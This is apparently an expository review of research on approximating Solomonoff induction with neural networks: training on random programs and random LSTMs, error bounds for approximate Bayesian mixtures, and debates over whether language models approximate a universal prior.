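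The network learns by minimizing its log loss, which is lowest when it gives each symbol its true conditional probability. Grau-Moya and colleagues count the loss only up to the end of each output, so the network learns the normalized prior. It could learn M itself if the data included an extra symbol for "no more output". But a program stopped by the time limit may just be slow, so they recommend leaving out the symbol in that case.

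The counting estimates converge to the normalized prior as the number of samples and all three limits go to infinity. The network's predictions also converge if the network can represent the distribution and training finds that representation. Grau-Moya and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic and say the conclusion follows tautologically from them. Their result therefore justifies the choice of training data but doesn't show that any actual network learns the prior.

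They also prove that the program bits can follow any computable probability measure, not just fair coin flips, as long as it gives every finite beginning of a program positive probability and every single infinite sequence probability zero. The result is still a universal prior, but for a different universal machine. In their experiments, a better choice of distribution raised the yield of interesting programs by a factor of 137.

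However, the distribution must be a proper measure. If each program has weight 4^−|p| instead of 2^−|p|, the resulting predictor infinitely often gives a probability below 1/3 to the bit that comes next in a sequence of fair coin flips. Schmidhuber's speed prior penalizes length in the same way. This is consistent with Filan and colleagues' suspicion that the speed prior has no good guarantee for random data.

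### What the networks learned

Grau-Moya and colleagues wrote their random programs in BrainPhoque, a small language with seven instructions. Each program ran for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and printed at most 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. They trained five kinds of network, each in three sizes: transformers (the architecture of large language models), LSTMs (networks that read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a memory), simpler recurrent networks, recurrent networks with an added stack, and recurrent networks with an added tape. They trained each network on 64 million sequences. The largest transformer, with six layers of width 256, was tiny compared with a language model.

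They also trained networks on two other kinds of data, for comparison.

| Training data | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| random suffix trees up to depth 24 | context tree weighting, which is optimal here | the largest transformer and LSTM match it |
| 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings | the true source | the largest transformer is best by a clear margin |
| random programs | an upper bound on the loss of Solomonoff's prior | the networks beat the bound |

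Larger networks generally did better on all three kinds of data. The suffix trees provide the clearest evidence because the exact answer is known. Transformers and LSTMs trained only on samples learned to predict like a Bayesian mixture of all the trees. But on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, the transformers failed, while the LSTMs still did well.

The result for random programs is harder to interpret because the bound can be much higher than M's loss. The bound is the loss of a predictor that gives weight only to a shortened version of the program that produced the output, while M sums the weights of all programs that print the same output. If the shortened program has 40 bits and a thousand others of that length print the same string, the bound is 40 bits but M's loss is only about 30. A network with a loss of 38 bits would be below the bound but still about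 8 bits worse than M.

Grau-Moya and colleagues then tested the networks trained on random programs on the other two kinds of data. Transformers transferred best to the algorithmic tasks and LSTMs to the suffix trees. They conclude that networks learn generally useful patterns from random programs, although they describe the transformers' gain in accuracy on the algorithmic tasks as small.

Network depth may be one obstacle. Naively simulating many programs in parallel for s steps takes a wide network with about s layers. Shortcuts sometimes exist for transformers, which can represent T steps of a finite automaton with a depth of order log T, but such a shortcut isn't guaranteed for an arbitrary program.

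### Random networks in place of random programs

*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) replaces the random programs with random networks. It passes a string of random characters through an LSTM with random weights, which makes the string partly predictable. It then passes some of the results through further random LSTMs to add more structure, and trains a transformer on the output.

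Bloem proves that repeated passes can imitate a universal machine. A random LSTM has some positive probability p of carrying out exactly one step of the machine, so n passes carry out n steps with probability p^n. Two more passes handle input and output, so the distribution after n + 2 passes dominates the distribution of the machine's outputs after n steps, but with a constant that shrinks exponentially in n. Even if p were 1/1,000, which is surely far too high, the constant for 1,000 steps would be about 2^-10,000. Bloem therefore doesn't claim dominance over the universal prior without a time limit.

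Bloem trained the transformers on about 20 million sequences of 512 characters, then tested them on real and artificial data without further training. On every dataset they did better than a uniform guess over the 256 possible characters, which has a loss of 8 bits per character. On English Wikipedia, a German book and two collections of program code, they also clearly beat a Markov model, which predicts from the last few characters and had learned from the same 512-character context. Larger transformers did better on these four datasets.

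On most of the artificial data, however, the Markov model was at least as good. One of these datasets repeats a simple pattern of six random bits followed by the same six bits in reverse. A short program can predict half of the characters with certainty, but the transformers didn't learn to do this. Bloem calls the word "universal" a slight overstatement for the method as implemented.

Bloem also tried the universal machine of Grau-Moya and colleagues as the source, with its limits raised by factors of up to 250, but the random LSTMs worked better. Bloem tentatively suggests that the LSTMs do more computation in the same time, because graphics processors run them efficiently, and that their outputs may resemble natural language more closely.

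Bloem also trained the pretrained network further on Wikipedia or on the Linux source code. It reached a similar final loss about a million sequences sooner than a network started from random weights. Pretraining took 20 million sequences, so it would have to be reused for about 20 such tasks before it saved any training overall. The pretrained network also kept much of its ability on other data, but Bloem leaves it to future work to measure how far this improves generalization.

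### Computable networks and an incomputable target

A trained network with fixed weights is a program, so by the diagonal argument there is a computable binary sequence on which its log loss is at least one bit on every symbol. If the network sees only the last 256 bits, this sequence is eventually periodic, because there are only finitely many contexts.

Such a sequence needn't be very complex. When the training data are synthetic, the training code and a random seed determine all the weights. If the code and seed take 100,000 bits, M's total loss on the entire sequence is little more than 100,000 bits. The network's loss reaches 100,000 bits after 100,000 symbols and keeps growing.

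Only a series of predictors, each using more samples and higher limits than the last, can converge to the normalized prior. This convergence is proven for counting, but for networks it also depends on training succeeding at every size, which nobody has proved. So a series of increasingly large networks is not yet known to be an anytime algorithm for Solomonoff's prior.

### Small average error, large error in rare environments

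Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, ask how much of the Bayesian guarantee survives if the network is only close to the mixture. Let η be the number of bits by which the network's expected total log loss exceeds that of the mixture, on data drawn from the mixture. In an environment μ with prior weight w, the expected sum of the network's squared prediction errors is then at most

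$$1.1\left(\log_2\frac1w+\frac{\eta}{w}\right)$$

The exact mixture needs only the first term. For η = 0.01 and w = 2^−30, the first term is 30 and the second is about 10 million.

The second term can't be avoided in general. Suppose an environment always prints the same sequence, and the mixture gives a beginning of this sequence a probability of about 2^−30. If the next ten million predictions along the sequence are replaced with coin flips, the expected loss under the mixture rises by less than 0.01 bits, because the mixture almost never produces this beginning. But in the environment itself, all ten million predictions are useless. Li and Teng prove that a universal mixture contains infinitely many environments in which errors of this order are possible.

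The extra error, averaged over environments by their prior weights, is only of order η. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why models can do well on broad benchmarks and badly on rare tasks. It is also a reason to add training data for rare but important tasks. If the environment's weight rises from 2^−30 to 2^−10 and η stays the same, the bound falls from over 10 million to about 22.

For a universal mixture, η can't stay finite on endless data. Suwandi (2026) states in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* that no single computable predictor stays within a fixed number of bits of such a mixture at all horizons. If η were finite, Li and Teng's bound would make the network's total error finite in every computable environment, which is impossible in the one that always outputs the bit to which the network assigns lower probability. The bound is therefore useful for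 a network only over a fixed number of steps, or for a narrower mixture.

An agent that plans with the network has a further problem, because its choices determine which predictions matter. In one of Suwandi's examples, the model overestimates the reward for only one sequence of L actions. If L is 20, this error adds less than a millionth of a bit to the expected training loss, but it leads the planner to choose that sequence. In the worst case, the error from rare environments and the error from rarely tried actions multiply.

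### The claim about language models

Several researchers apply this reasoning to large language models, whose training text contains a huge variety of tasks. Ideally, a model that minimizes log loss on data from many tasks becomes a Bayesian mixture that weights each task by how well it fits the text so far. On this view, a language model that learns a new task from a few examples in its prompt is performing an approximate Bayesian update. With enough variety in the data, the mixture would become increasingly universal.

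Grau-Moya and colleagues write that one could see this ability as a sign of "a rough approximation of Solomonoff induction". Suwandi cites two further papers from 2025. Nathan Young and Michael Witbrock examine the hypothesis that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction, and Jun Wan and Lingrui Mei interpret language-model training through algorithmic information theory. Genewein and colleagues describe pretraining on internet text as a resource-bounded approximation of universal compression that improves with scale.

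Suwandi objects that such arguments don't establish how close any deployed model is to the mixture. A low loss on some collection of text doesn't measure η. A fixed context window also sets a lower limit on η that training can't remove. If the data contain a random bit that appears again after the model has lost access to it, the model's loss is one bit higher than that of a predictor with full memory.

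The weights of the mixture are another difficulty, because in a text corpus they depend on what people write about, not on the length of programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues consider this an advantage, since a universal machine doesn't necessarily give human tasks a high probability. But their theorem about other distributions requires every program to keep some weight, and nobody has shown that a finite corpus gives every program some weight.

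*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) reports Sterkenburg's stronger 2018 objection that no computable approximation can have any of the optimality properties of Solomonoff induction. This holds for guarantees that cover every computable environment, but Li and Teng's results show that part of the guarantee can still hold for a restricted class of tasks. One can therefore defend only the narrower claim that a language model may approximate a Bayesian mixture of the kinds of task in its training data, and that it does so better on common tasks than on rare ones. Calling this Solomonoff induction adds little unless one also names the universal machine, because almost any predictor approximates the prior of some machine, as Sterkenburg pointed out.

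### Incomputable ideals as guides

Genewein and colleagues nevertheless think that the ideal can guide research on large systems. They measure present systems by average reward under the universal prior, which AIXI maximizes, and treat AIXI as the upper end of that scale. They add that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so one should compare it with a network's architecture and training method, or else give it the network's training data before comparing it with the finished model.

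The theory also suggests training a very large predictor on very broad data, then adding planning. Self-AIXI supports this method because it does most of the work of planning through prediction. Genewein and colleagues conclude that the current approach might lead to superintelligence without meeting a fundamental theoretical obstacle, if the models are expressive enough and the training methods powerful enough. They call their arguments "neither complete nor conclusive", and note that current models still have trouble with continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning.

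They also acknowledge that giving brute-force search more computing power fails in nearly every realistic domain. Progress has come from better priors, heuristics and shortcuts that make the search more efficient. This weakens the link to computability theory, where approximations improve by running more programs for longer. Limit computability shows that a target can be approached, but it doesn't explain the empirical finding that actual systems improve with scale.

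*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that is part of its environment. Its example environment is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. The grid can run any program, so a finite region of cells can be an agent. A larger region has more memory, but the world around it is still infinitely larger. This limit does not apply to AIXI, but only because AIXI is unbounded and incomputable.

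If the world is always too big to learn completely, an agent may do best to keep adapting. Lewandowski and colleagues propose a goal called interactivity, under which an agent seeks complex behaviour that it can still learn to predict from its past experience. An agent's size limits its interactivity, and an agent that stops learning is suboptimal. In their experiments, deep nonlinear networks had difficulty sustaining interactivity, while deep linear networks sustained more of it as they grew.

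The conclusion that learning must never stop depends on this goal. In an infinite grid, an agent rewarded for keeping one cell black may need to learn very little. The limit on size holds for any goal, so no agent inside such a world can be the endpoint that Genewein and colleagues describe, though a series of larger agents could still improve by their measure. The two views agree on continual learning, because AIXI updates its beliefs after every percept, while a network with fixed weights can adapt only through what fits in its context or memory.
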